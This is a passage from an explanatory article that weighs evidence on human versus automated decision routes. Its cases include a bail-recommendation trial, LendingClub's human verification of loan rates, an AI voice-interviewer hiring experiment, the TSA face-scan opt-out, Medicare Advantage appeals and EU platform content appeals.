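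The judge deferred somewhat to the recommendation but did not adopt it automatically, and still went against it in about a quarter of the cases in which it was shown.

It is harder to establish whether the decisions got better. Ben-Michael and colleagues call a decision correct if the judge released someone who then stayed out of trouble, or demanded cash bail from someone who would have got into trouble if released without it. Nobody can observe what people who got cash bail would have done without it. Some stayed in jail because they could not pay. Others paid and went free, but having money at stake may have made them behave differently than if they had only signed a promise.

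As in the hypothetical loan trial, random assignment still lets the researchers calculate the difference in errors between decisions made with and without the score, as long as arrestees do not know whether the judge saw it.

The recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, as measured by missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. It also did not significantly change the number of needless cash bails or of releases that went wrong. When the recommendation was harsh, 8 more people in every 100 had to post bail. Given these results, they were probably no better chosen than the people the judge would have picked unaided.

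The researchers did not set an equivalence margin. Their estimates, which they describe as relatively precise, rule out a large benefit but not a small one. They also searched for the best rule for deciding when to show the judge the recommendation. For new crimes, the best rule showed it only for people with high scores on all three risks, and it reduced the judge's errors by about one case in a hundred.

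### When the algorithm decides alone

Judges made all the bail decisions in Dane County. Ben-Michael and colleagues could still estimate how well the algorithm would have decided, because they had its recommendation for every case and knew what happened to everyone the judges released.

The judge did not see the algorithm's recommendation in 943 cases. This comparison depends only on the 284 of them in which the judge's decision differed from that recommendation. In 195 of those, the judge released someone for whom the algorithm recommended cash bail, and the outcome is on record. Suppose, hypothetically, that 10 of these people committed a violent crime. The algorithm would have been right about those 10, but cash bail would have been unnecessary for the other 185.

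That leaves 89 people from whom the judge demanded cash bail although the algorithm recommended release. How they would have behaved if released without bail is unknown. In the best case for the algorithm, all 89 would have behaved well, and the judge demanded bail from them needlessly. In the worst case, following the algorithm would have released 89 people who went on to commit violent crimes. Even in the best case, following the algorithm would mean demanding needless bail from 96 more people than the judge did, in return for identifying 10 who turned violent.

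The researchers can narrow this range by using the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation. In that group, the judge released 89 percent of the people with a lenient recommendation, compared with 85 percent in the other group, so fewer outcomes are missing. Because the groups were formed at random, what the researchers learn about people with a lenient recommendation in one group also applies to those in the other.

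Whether 96 needless bails are worse than 10 wrong releases depends on how much weight a needless bail gets:

total harm = wrong releases + weight × needless bails

With a weight of 1, the two mistakes are equally bad. In the invented example, the judge does less harm at any weight above about 0.10, because at that weight 96 needless bails do as much harm as roughly 10 wrong releases.

With the real outcomes and allowing for chance, Ben-Michael and colleagues find that the judge alone is preferable on violent crime at any weight of 0.35 or more. Someone who thinks a needless cash bail is at least about a third as bad as releasing a person who then commits a violent crime should prefer the judge. For missed court dates the threshold is 1.63, so the judge is clearly preferable only to someone who thinks needless bail is considerably worse than a missed hearing. (The paper's introduction describes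 the algorithm as significantly less accurate on missed court dates too, but a threshold above 1 means that the data do not settle the matter at equal weights.)

Below these thresholds, the trial does not show whether the judge or the algorithm is better. This includes a weight of 0.1, which is the weight used by a voter who would accept ten needless bails to prevent one release that leads to violence. But the data did not favour the algorithm at any weight between 0.01 and 100.

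The algorithm recommended needless bail more often than judges imposed it, especially for arrestees who were not white, even though race is not one of its inputs. For white arrestees and for women, the comparison was inconclusive on missed court dates and on new crime in general. An average threshold therefore hides that some people have much more to gain from a human decision than others.

The researchers also gave the same facts about each arrestee to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too would have required far more needless bail than the judge did. Much stronger models exist now, so this result is weak evidence of how a current one would perform. The method is still useful because anyone with the trial's data can run a new model on the old cases and compare its choices with the judge's, without letting it decide any real cases.

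### How far the bail result reaches

The trial is encouraging for an arrestee who wants a human to decide, because the judge was more lenient than the algorithm and did not make significantly more wrong releases.

However, the leniency was largely one person's. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that a single judge handled all the cases in the original study, both with and without the score. Differences between judges therefore cannot distort the comparison, but another judge might follow the score without question or be harsher than it suggests. The large number of cases makes the estimate for this judge more precise but does not show how judges differ.

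A judge who sees hundreds of recommendations may also learn to predict the algorithm's recommendation in cases where it is hidden. The measured effect of the score would then be too small. Ben-Michael and colleagues kept only first arrests, partly to limit the influence of one case on another. This excludes repeat appearances by the same person, but the judge could still learn from other people's scores.

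The definition of a correct decision is also debatable. Cash bail counts as correct for anyone who would have offended if released without it, even if that person would have paid the bail and offended anyway. A stricter definition would count only the crimes that bail prevents, but testing it requires stronger assumptions about what people would have done. The analysis, which Ben-Michael and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, is interim and covers around 40 percent of the trial's cases.

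*Triage Score* (2026) describes a sister trial in Utah, where judges in four counties made the first bail decision on paper, without a hearing. They had the charges, the police officer's sworn statement, whatever they found in an online search of criminal records and, in randomly chosen cases, the PSA. The researchers could therefore see everything the judge saw. In Dane County the judge held a hearing, which might help a judge do better than a formula. A judge who reads only papers loses most of that advantage, as does a loan officer who decides from Marta's file without speaking to her.

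Neither trial measured whether a human decision costs more or takes longer, because every arrestee went before a judge in any case.

### Human checks on LendingClub's interest rates

LendingClub ran the largest peer-to-peer lending platform in the United States, where investors funded loans to individuals. An algorithm assigned each borrower an interest rate. The company then verified some borrowers, some of them chosen at random, so a person reviewed some loans that had no feature that required review.

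In *Second Opinions*, Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026) studied what human review adds to algorithmic pricing. Using data from 2007 to 2020, they grouped LendingClub borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles, then compared those the company had verified with those it had not. The verified borrowers paid significantly higher interest rates.

Borrowers whose rates went up after a human check were also more likely to default than the algorithm's rate implied. Taken at face value, this is strong evidence that the reviewers exercised real judgment. If they had confirmed the software's rates without looking, like the hypothetical Anna, the rates would not have changed, and if they had raised rates at random, as Carla would have, the increases would not have predicted default.

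A higher interest rate makes a loan harder to repay, so the reviewers might have caused the defaults they seemed to foresee. To separate the two explanations, Woo and colleagues used a shock to LendingClub's funding in 2016. Such a shock should move interest rates for reasons unrelated to any particular borrower, so the researchers could estimate how much a higher rate by itself raises defaults. They conclude that the reviewers mainly recognised risk that the algorithm had missed.

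The human route was more accurate than the automated one but more expensive for the borrower. If a human check raised the rate on Marta's €8,000 loan from 10 to 11 percent, she would pay about €185 more over four years. Whether the human route passes a test of equivalence therefore depends on whether the bank's promise was about accuracy or about cost to the borrower.

The verified and unverified borrowers looked the same on paper, and the verified borrowers paid more partly because chance had sent them to a human. If they really were riskier than the algorithm estimated, the software had given them a discount by mistake, and they arguably have no complaint about losing it, though the borrowers whom nobody checked kept theirs. A bank that tells customers they can have a human "at no disadvantage" would mislead them if the human typically raises the price.

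Some of the increase may reflect caution rather than better information. Woo and colleagues model a reviewer who considers underestimating a risk worse than overestimating it, and so adds a little to the rate to be safe, perhaps because a bad loan would reflect on them or because they distrust the algorithm. Suppose reviewers raise rates by an amount that would be justified if 5 more borrowers in every 100 defaulted, but only 3 more do. The part of the increase that corresponds to the other 2 comes from caution, and borrowers pay it even though their risk doesn't justify it. A bank could make this calculation from its own records and ask reviewers to stop adding that part.

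The strength of the study's evidence depends mainly on what LendingClub's verification involved. *FedIncome* (2026) describes the three income verification categories in the company's data. For a "verified" borrower, documents such as pay stubs, tax returns or bank statements supported the stated income. For a "source verified" borrower, the company had confirmed where the income came from but had not independently confirmed the amount. All other borrowers had only reported a figure.

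This casts doubt on the explanation in *Second Opinions* that humans and software drew different conclusions from the same information. A reviewer with a stack of pay stubs has more information than an algorithm with one self-reported number. The reviewers' increases would then show the value of checking documents, and software that read the same documents might do as well. That would still be useful to someone like Marta, whose employer's letter could correct her file whether a person or software reads it.

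Selection was also less random here than in Wisconsin. LendingClub chose some borrowers for verification because something about them warranted it, and matching on recorded credit profiles removes only the recorded differences. If the company relied partly on signs of risk that the researchers could not see, verified borrowers would have higher interest rates and more defaults even if the reviewers had contributed nothing. The comparison would be much stronger if it covered only borrowers whom the company had selected at random and could identify as such.

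Defaults and final interest rates exist only for loans that went ahead. The comparison therefore leaves out borrowers who gave up when asked for tax returns, or whose loans fell through because of what the returns showed. It also leaves out the hours that other borrowers spent collecting documents. A bank repeating the study should count both.

The borrowers in this study did not ask for a human reviewer, so its findings apply to review before the decision. People who request a review after a refusal usually have little to lose, since the worst a reviewer can do is refuse again. Someone who got a loan at a high rate has more to lose, because a careful reviewer may decide that the rate should be higher still. A bank could remove that risk by promising that a requested review will never make the terms worse. The bank would give up some accuracy, but borrowers could try to get a mistake corrected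 without risking a worse loan.

### A recruiter or an AI on the phone

The largest of the three experiments took place between March and June 2025 at PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for American and European clients. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to three groups. An AI voice agent was to interview 40,103 applicants, human recruiters were to interview 13,557, and the other 13,396 could choose between them.

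Recruiters and the AI followed the same interview guide, which covered up to 14 topics, and both could ask follow-up questions. The AI said at the start of the call that it was an AI and that a human would make the decision. After the interview, applicants took a test of language and analytical skills. A recruiter then looked at the interview and the test scores and decided whether to make an offer.

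A human therefore made every hiring decision in the experiment, and only the interview was automated. The results compare human and AI interviewers under that arrangement, so they do not show what would happen if software also chose whom to hire. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, reviewed 40 representative works on AI in recruitment and found none establishing that a system could safely make the final decision.

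The applicants with an AI interviewer did better at every stage:

| Share of all assigned applicants | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Still employed after a month | 5.42% | 4.62% |

The first row shows the 12 percent increase in offers that Jabarian and Henkel report. For someone who wants a human interviewer, the human route reduced the chance of an offer by about a tenth, from 97 to 87 per 1,000 applicants.

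This also shows why a margin has to suit the outcome. The 90 percent interval around the gap runs from about 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points. The human route would easily pass with the 5-point margin that Marta's bank used for loans, but so would one that halved applicants' chances of an offer. If the company had promised that a human interviewer would reduce the offer rate by no more than a tenth, the human route would fail, because the data do not rule out a larger reduction.

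The later results are evidence that the increase in offers did not come from lower standards. In both groups, 82 percent of the people who started work were still there a month later. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired. But a month is a short time in any job, and the people who started are no longer a random group, because the interviews influenced who got that far.

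Recruiters at the company had expected the opposite. In a survey after the experiment, 36 percent predicted fewer offers after AI interviews and 15 percent predicted more. They were wrong on average about how well a human interview serves applicants, which is a reason to run the experiment instead of asking the staff.

### Why the AI interviews led to more offers

Jabarian and Henkel attribute the difference mainly to the information the interviews produced. In the transcripts, the typical AI interview covered nine topics, compared with five in the typical human interview. Applicants also have less chance to make their case when an interview ends early. Human recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant did not meet some requirement, such as living near enough to the office, while the AI ended about 7 percent early for such reasons.

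But the experiment changed both who conducted the interview and whether the interviewer made the decision. Recruiters decided on the applicants they had interviewed themselves, but after an AI interview, a recruiter who had never spoken to the applicant decided from the recording and transcript. Part of the gain may therefore come from separating the interviewer from the decision-maker. Recruiters scored AI interviews higher than their own, mostly by giving middling scores where they would otherwise have given low ones. When making offers after an AI interview, they also relied less on the interview and more on the language test.

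A company could test this explanation by having one recruiter conduct the interview and another decide from the recording. If offers rose just as much, applicants who want a human interviewer could have one without the lower chance of an offer.

The AI also failed in ways that a recruiter does not. It had technical problems in 7 percent of interviews, and in another 5 percent the applicant refused to continue. The offer rate of 9.73 percent includes these people, because the researchers counted all applicants in the group to which they were randomly assigned. An average gain of one offer in a hundred does not help an applicant whose call crashed, and the company would need a human route at least for those cases.

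In the company's survey, the two groups gave similar ratings of how they were treated during the process. Applicants found the AI less natural to talk to, but those it interviewed were less likely to say they had felt discriminated against because of their gender (3.3 percent, compared with 6 percent of those interviewed by a recruiter). Only 14 percent of the people invited to the survey completed it, so these figures are based on a few dozen complaints.

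### The faster interview and the slower decision

An AI can call at any hour, so one would expect the automated route to be quicker. Jabarian and Henkel measured the time between stages for people who applied remotely and eventually started a job:

| Median number of days | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| From application to interview | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| From interview to offer | 6.69 | 2.58 |
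| From offer to first day at work | 12 | 12 |
| From application to first day at work | 22 | 19 |

With the AI, these applicants reached the interview less than five hours sooner but then waited about four days longer for the offer. Recruiters can decide almost at once after speaking to someone themselves, but they have to find time to go through a recording. The overall difference of three days falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it could be due to chance.

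The figures include the time files spent waiting as well as the time recruiters spent on them, so more staff at the review stage might remove most of the delay. If the company had measured speed only up to the interview, it would have reported that its automated route was faster. The figures also leave out the more than nine in ten applicants who did not get a job, who have just as much reason to want a prompt answer.

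Jabarian and Henkel registered an analysis plan for *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (2025) before the experiment began, which limits how far they could pick their results afterwards. Jabarian took an unpaid post as the company's chief AI economist after the study was complete. A more basic limitation is that the jobs were entry-level, the interviews lasted 10 to 20 minutes and the questions were largely standard. A recruiter's ability to depart from the script may be worth more when the job is unusual or the applicant's history is hard to fit into 14 topics.

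### Who chose the human

In the third group, 78 percent of the applicants who made a choice picked the AI. The share was 82 percent among those who applied remotely and 69 percent among those who came to an office.

The conditions of the choice favored the AI, so this result does not show a general preference for machines. The AI was available immediately, while a recruiter had to find a free slot. Remote applicants who did not choose within a certain time got a call from the AI, which explained how it worked before asking which interviewer they wanted, so they were already talking to it when they chose. In the office, where a recruiter asked the question, nearly a third wanted a human. All applicants also knew that a person would make the final decision, so choosing the AI did not mean giving up human judgment.

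Applicants who chose a recruiter scored higher than the others on the language test (3.37 out of 6 against 3.14) and the analytical test (49.8 out of 100 against 47.5). This selection effect runs in the opposite direction to the one Marta's bank might expect, where people with complicated finances opt out. A company that compared only applicants who had chosen for themselves would make its human interviewers look better than they were.

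Part of the gap may have another cause, because applicants took the tests after the interview and some dropped out in between. Among people who had applied in person and had no choice of interviewer, those interviewed by the AI also had slightly lower language scores. Jabarian and Henkel compared applicants who had chosen an interviewer with those who had been assigned the same kind. After the researchers controlled for other characteristics, three of the four differences in test scores were no longer significant. A reasonable reading of the evidence is that stronger applicants prefer a human, but the effect is small.

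Random assignment also makes it possible to estimate whether the people who chose a recruiter gained from it. The paper's totals imply 1,236 offers in the group with a choice, or 9.2 percent, half a percentage point less than in the group assigned to the AI. About 21 percent of the group with a choice took a human interviewer. If having the choice affected only those applicants' chances of an offer, as in an encouragement design, then having a recruiter lowered their chances by about 2.4 points (0.5 ÷ 0.21). The 90 percent interval for this loss runs from just above zero to 4.7 points, so its size is very uncertain, but there is no sign in these figures that applicants who wanted a human did better with one.

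### When the choice itself becomes evidence

If stronger applicants tend to choose a human recruiter, an employer can learn something about an applicant's strength from the choice alone. Suppose that 500 strong and 500 weak applicants apply for a job, and that 30 percent of the strong ones and 15 percent of the weak ones ask for a human. That group has 150 strong and 75 weak applicants, so two-thirds of it is strong, compared with about 45 percent of the 775 applicants who accept the AI.

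Most weak applicants accept the AI interview, so an employer who knows this can mark down everyone who accepted it before hearing their interviews. This hurts weak applicants as a group, and it also hurts strong applicants who chose the AI because it could call on a Sunday.

Jabarian and a co-author, Pëllumb Reshidi, examined this problem in *Choice as Signal*, which uses the data from the hiring experiment to build a model of how applicants and employers behave. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises the three situations that they compared:

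| What employers and applicants do | Who gains and who loses |
|---|---|
| Employers ignore the choice | Applicants gain and employers lose, because more people get jobs, including poor matches |
| Employers use the choice and applicants do not know | Employers and strong applicants gain, and weak applicants lose |
| Employers use the choice and applicants know it | Employers and strong applicants gain slightly, and weak applicants are still worse off than under random assignment |

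Applicants in the model choose the interviewer they think will make them look stronger. In the last situation, some weak applicants would also ask for a human to protect themselves, but those who expect a recruiter to notice their weaknesses have no good option.

These conclusions go well beyond what the experiment observed. It recorded which interviewer people chose, how they scored on the tests, whom the recruiters hired and who stayed. It did not observe employers marking people down for choosing the AI. Recruiters had instructions to apply the same criteria to everyone, and they could not see whether remote applicants had chosen their interviewer or been assigned one. The gains and losses in the table come from the model, as does a further finding that combining human and AI screening gives the best overall result. These results depend on the model's assumptions about how well applicants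 know their own ability and how cleverly employers interpret an applicant's choice of interviewer.

The mechanism is still plausible, and it affects any opt-out that the decision-maker can see. Both the White House's principle and California's rules are meant to protect people who opt out, but an employer can draw a statistical conclusion from the choice without intending to retaliate. In hiring, this may disadvantage the people who stay with the machine. In lending, a bank might conclude that customers who ask for a human have something to explain, and the opt-out would then hurt the people it was meant to protect.

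Chicago Booth suggests that policy may need to limit how firms use such data, or to require arbitrary assignment to interviewers. Arbitrary assignment would remove both the signal and the opt-out. Hiding the choice from the person who decides is better, since applicants keep their choice and the experiment showed that a large recruiter can hide it, at least for remote applicants. This is harder when the applicant chooses to be interviewed by the decision-maker.

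Employers will be tempted to consider whether an applicant chose the AI or a human, because in the model they do worse when they ignore that choice. A regulator could test whether they use it by having the company show the choice to recruiters on a random half of the files and hide it on the rest. If applicants who chose the AI get fewer offers when recruiters can see their choice, recruiters are holding it against them.

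## Opt-out and appeal routes in practice

The company in the Philippine hiring experiment asked some applicants whether they wanted a recruiter or an AI. Most organisations don't ask, so people have to learn that a human route exists, request it, wait, put up with however they are treated for asking, and get a result. Some drop out at every stage, and these losses compound.

Suppose that 1,000 of the people whom Marta's bank refuses would want a human review if they knew they could have one:

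| Stage | Share who get through | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Learn that the route exists | 40% | 400 |
| Ask for it | 50% | 200 |
| Wait until the bank answers | 80% | 160 |
| Escape penalties or pressure to give up | 90% | 144 |
| Get a decision from a human | 90% | 130 |

Only 13 percent of applicants reach the end of the route, but a bank that measured just the last stage could report a 90 percent success rate. For every 1,000 applicants, raising that rate to 100 percent would help 14 more people, while telling 80 percent of applicants about the route instead of 40 percent would help 130 more.

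The multiplication works only if the bank calculates each share among the people who completed the previous stage. People who have already asked and waited are more persistent than the average applicant, so a rate taken from another group can be misleading.

### Declining a face scan at the airport

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, uses cameras to compare travellers' faces with the photos on their identity documents. Travellers may decline and have an officer check their identity instead. TSA's policy is that this "will not take longer" and that travellers who decline keep their place in line. Few organisations promise equivalence so plainly. Taken literally, the policy allows no extra time, which no trial can confirm, so a tester would have to accept a small delay, such as 30 seconds.

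The largest collection of travellers' experiences comes from the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group that wants TSA to halt the programme. It put a questionnaire on its website and publicised it through social media, email and newsletters. *Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025) analysed 420 responses about flights from March 2024, when TSA considered the programme fully operational, to June 2025. The responses covered 91 airports.

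Ninety-nine percent of these travellers said that no officer had told them they could opt out. Only four people had been told. Seventy-four percent said they had received no clear information about the programme, and 55 percent had seen no sign about opting out. Marketplace's *Travelers aren't big fans of TSA's facial recognition program, report finds* (2025) mistakenly gives the 74 percent as the share who did not know they could opt out. Only 95 of the 420 travellers wrote that they had been unaware of that option.

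The responses can be arranged by stage. Of the 411 people who said whether they had asked to opt out, 8 simply had not asked and gave no obstacle as the reason. That leaves 403:

| What happened | People lost | People left | Share who got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know they could opt out | 83 | 320 | 79% |
| Were scanned before they could ask | 48 | 272 | 85% |
| Felt too uncomfortable to ask | 35 | 237 | 87% |
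| Asked, but failed or could not tell whether they had succeeded | 42 | 195 | 82% |

No stage lost much more than a fifth of the people who reached it, but only 48 percent ended up with a manual check. Some of the others might have accepted the scan anyway, so the table is a better measure of how many people lost the chance to have a manual check than of how many wanted one and didn't get it.

Travellers who got the manual check did not always receive ordinary treatment. Twenty-seven described being set aside for extra screening after opting out, which in one case contributed to a missed flight. Among the 192 people who described how officers had treated them, 130 reported something negative, such as an officer who sighed, shouted or called them stupid, and 64 reported respect; two reported both. Treatment depended so much on the officer that the promise of ordinary treatment is hard to assess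 from an average. Two accounts from March 2025 come from the same Las Vegas airport, listed under its old and new names. In the first, the officer said "That's fine", checked the licence and let the traveller pass. In the second, an officer closed her lane, left the traveller waiting for five minutes, studied the documents for another five and recommended accepting the photo next time.

### What volunteered accounts can establish

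These percentages do not represent American air travellers in general, because people chose whether to respond and heard about the questionnaire from a campaign. Travellers whom an officer insulted had more reason to respond than those who passed in ten seconds, so hostility is probably over-reported. But the campaign also taught people that they could opt out, and one respondent in Boston said that asking would have felt uncomfortable without its webinar. Ordinary travellers probably know less about the opt-out. If only a quarter of them knew about it, and the other stages stayed as in the table, about 15 percent would get a manual check.

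How much a biased sample matters depends on the finding. The sample had 4 people who were told about the opt-out and 416 who were not. If officers really told half of all travellers, those who were not told would have to be about 100 times as likely to respond. That is hard to believe, so it is safe to conclude that officers seldom mention the opt-out. The finding about treatment is much weaker. If officers treated only one in ten travellers badly, those travellers would have to be about 18 times as likely as the others to describe their treatment, which is quite possible in a questionnaire that a campaign passed around.

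TSA's own complaint records probably understate problems with face scans. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency, found 97 complaints about the scans between May 2023 and February 2024, while TSA receives around 2,000 reports of all kinds a day. The complaint form had no category for facial recognition, and travellers who think the scan is compulsory are unlikely to complain that nobody offered them a choice.

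PCLOB's *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by TSA* (2025) supports part of the campaign's case, and this support is valuable because the board's staff had access to programme documents and evaluations. According to Biometric Update, the staff concluded that signs and officers' instructions had often failed to make clear that the scan was voluntary. An officer told Senator Jeff Merkley, a leading critic of the programme, that opting out would cause a delay. The Record reports that the staff also insisted that participation must remain optional.

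TSA's defenders describe the same procedure very differently. HSToday's *Modern Identity Checks at the Checkpoint* argues that travellers can refuse on the spot "without delay or penalty", and that signs and officers tell them they can. The claim about officers conflicts with the campaign's most robust finding. The claim about delay could be true of most travellers, since glancing at a licence takes little time, but nobody has good evidence either way. Twelve senators noted in November 2024 that TSA had given Congress no evidence that face scans shorten waiting times, and the agency does not appear to have published timings comparing the two routes.

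The TSA scan still seems to be formally voluntary in 2026. Deep Arrival, a small travel site, reports that TSA continues to describe it that way, and that a bipartisan group of senators thinks the programme has grown faster than the rules meant to keep it voluntary.

### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

At an airport, people drop out mainly before they reach a human. In American health insurance, people who appeal usually win, so it matters more when others never get that far. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people. They often require *prior authorisation*, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. If it refuses, the patient or the doctor can appeal.

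KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, the latest year with figures for the whole market. Patients or doctors appealed 11.5 percent of these denials, and insurers wholly or partly overturned 80.7 percent of those appealed.

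It would be easy to conclude that four in five denials are wrong. But a doctor with a strong case and good paperwork is more likely to appeal than one who expected the refusal. Divided among all denials, the figures look like this:

| What happened to the denial | Share of all denials |
|---|---|
| Someone appealed and the insurer overturned it | 9.3% |
| Someone appealed and the insurer upheld it | 2.2% |
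| Nobody appealed | 88.5% |

Assuming every reversal corrected a mistake, the appeal figures alone are consistent with an error rate anywhere from 9.3 percent, if every unappealed denial was correct, to 97.8 percent, if every unappealed denial was wrong.

Successful appeals still set a minimum for the number of wrong decisions, regardless of who chooses to appeal. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who work at Meta, show this in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a paper on content moderation. Fewer appeals make the minimum less informative but do not make it false. The minimum is valid only if the reviewer judged the same evidence by the same standard as the first decision-maker. That condition often fails in health insurance, because an appeal may succeed when a doctor supplies a missing document. If half of the reversals happened this way, the minimum would fall to about 4.7 percent.

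An earlier check shows how far apart these measures can be. The inspector general of the US health department drew a random sample of denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in 2019. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2022) reports that 13 percent of the denied requests for coverage had met Medicare's rules. In the same year, people appealed 7.5 percent of denials and won more than eight in ten of those appeals, so at least about 6 percent of all denials were wrong. The random sample's figure was roughly twice that minimum, but only about a sixth of the reversal rate. It is a much better guide to how often insurers wrongly refuse care, because the sample included denials whether or not anyone appealed them.

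Figures for 2025 are less complete. The largest insurers overturned 67 percent of appealed denials of non-urgent requests, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). Insurers only have to publish percentages, so an insurer that reports no successful appeals may have received no appeals. The 80.7 and 67 percent figures cover different insurers and requests, so the fall is not evidence of a change.

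Insurers must publish how long they take to decide the original request, typically about a day, but not how long they take to decide an appeal, when speed matters most. A patient who wins an appeal after three weeks in a hospital bed therefore counts the same as one who wins the next morning.

### Whether automation caused the denials

None of these national figures separates denials that software influenced from those it did not. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) comes closest to such a comparison. It examined requests to enter a skilled nursing facility in June 2024. The 19 insurers in the study denied 12 percent of the requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18 percent of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95 percent of those.

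Half of the requests went through naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that also works for other insurers. LeadingAge, an association of care providers, says naviHealth uses an algorithm to decide on authorisations and how long stays last. The company denied 14 percent of requests, compared with 11 percent for insurers that handled them internally and 9 percent for other contractors. Insurers overturned 97 percent of naviHealth's denials on appeal.

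The overturn rate for naviHealth's denials is weak evidence against its algorithm, because insurers overturned nearly all appealed denials, whoever had issued them. NaviHealth issued about 58 percent of all the denials. If people appealed its denials as often as the others, insurers must have overturned about 92 percent of the rest of the appealed denials. NaviHealth's rate is higher, but some of the other insurers and contractors may use software too. Its higher denial rate is better evidence of a problem, though a difference in patients could also explain it.

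A Senate inquiry offers weaker evidence. It found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rates rose every year while the insurer was introducing automated processes, according to Axios (2024). Automation may not have caused the rise, because an insurer trying to cut spending might well have both automated and denied more often.

Reversal rates depend much more on the type of care than on naviHealth's involvement. Insurers overturned 43 percent of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation and 36 percent for long-term hospital care, according to Healthcare Brew's report on a companion study by the inspector general. A single reversal rate for Medicare Advantage therefore combines very different decisions.

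UnitedHealth overturned 99.7 percent of its appealed nursing-facility denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. At that rate, a patient's outcome depends almost entirely on whether someone appeals. About a fifth of patients use this human route, and the rest get no benefit from it. The high rate is also weak evidence that anyone examined the appeals, because a reviewer who approved every one unread would produce nearly the same figure.

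### Complaints to online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets people complain free of charge when a platform removes their post, suspends their account or leaves up something they reported. Platforms may not decide these complaints solely by automated means. People can also take the dispute to an independent out-of-court body, but its decisions do not bind the platform.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, published on his personal blog, compiles the platforms' official reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms that disclosed outcomes reversed, in whole or in part, 39 percent of about 45 million decisions. TikTok reversed 46 percent, YouTube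 just under 10 percent and the clothing retailer SHEIN 94 percent.

The gap between TikTok and YouTube could mean that TikTok makes more mistakes, that YouTube's users complain about weaker cases, or that YouTube's reviewers look less carefully. The counts are consistent with all three explanations. One minute of human review for each of TikTok's 15.4 million complaints would occupy about 260 full-time staff for the half-year, and five minutes each would occupy about 1,300. Either is feasible for a company of that size, so the volume alone does not prove that the review is nominal.

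Another possible check is to compare a platform's reversals with its claims about its accuracy. TikTok's complaint figures imply about 7.1 million reversals. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) lists 258.7 million actions that TikTok reported taking on its own initiative under its rules, and a stated precision of 97.6 percent. At that precision, about 2.4 percent of the items the moderation system flags are flagged wrongly, while the reversals amount to 2.8 percent of the actions. The mismatch is worth investigating but proves little, because the complaints may concern other decisions, including earlier ones and decisions to leave posts up. It would also disappear if 13 percent of the reversals did not correct real errors.

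Platforms' moderation records are too inconsistent to show how automated decisions compare with human ones. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their transparency reports, yet marked none of their entries in the EU's public database as fully automated. X marked nearly all its entries as non-automated, although it often acted almost instantly.

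The Act also lets platforms stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. Platforms did this about 1.65 million times in the same half-year, and YouTube accounted for 1.5 million of them. Some limit is necessary to keep out spam. But the same reviewers may decide both whether a complaint fails and whether it was abusive, so a careless review can lead to a person losing the current case and being refused a review of the next one.

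### What happens outside the platform

Very few people go on to an out-of-court dispute. Maynard counts 14,989 in the half-year, or roughly one for every 1,800 complaints that platforms rejected. The *Transparency Report* (2025) of Appeals Centre Europe, one of the out-of-court bodies, attributes people's awareness of this route partly to how prominently each platform mentions it. A platform therefore has some control over how many people challenge its decisions.

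Out-of-court bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5 percent of the disputes they decided, but in many of these cases no human reviewed the post. In Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026, 72 percent of about 10,300 decisions were default rulings for the user because the platform had not supplied the content. When staff could examine the content, they disagreed with the platform 59 percent of the time.

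For every 100 disputes people sent to the centre, about 52 were eligible. Given how often the centre could examine the content, about 15 of those 52 would get a real review, and 9 would end in a reviewed decision in the user's favour. People with suspended accounts did worst, because the centre received the content in fewer than 150 of their more than 5,000 eligible cases.

The dispute centre took 65 days on average to reach a decision, and platforms may not act on decisions in the user's favour. A photographer from Czechia submitted a dispute in December 2025 over a nude photo that followed Facebook's rules, and Meta restored the photo in March 2026. Most users cannot count on a similar result, because platforms do not consistently tell the centre whether they have carried out its decisions.

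Another body, User Rights in Berlin, does track this. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports how often the body's users got what they had asked for, either because the platform gave way early or because it followed the ruling. The share was 69 percent for TikTok, 53 percent for LinkedIn and below 7 percent for Meta's platforms. Two of the article's authors work for User Rights, which has an interest in showing that platforms should cooperate. Still, the difference between TikTok and Meta is too large to dismiss, and this success rate is the figure that matters most to a user deciding whether to spend two months on a dispute.

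### An audit with matched requests

None of the three cases includes a direct comparison of what happens to similar people who take different routes. A *mystery-shopper audit* can provide one. Trained testers pose as ordinary customers, make requests that differ only in the route, and record what happens.

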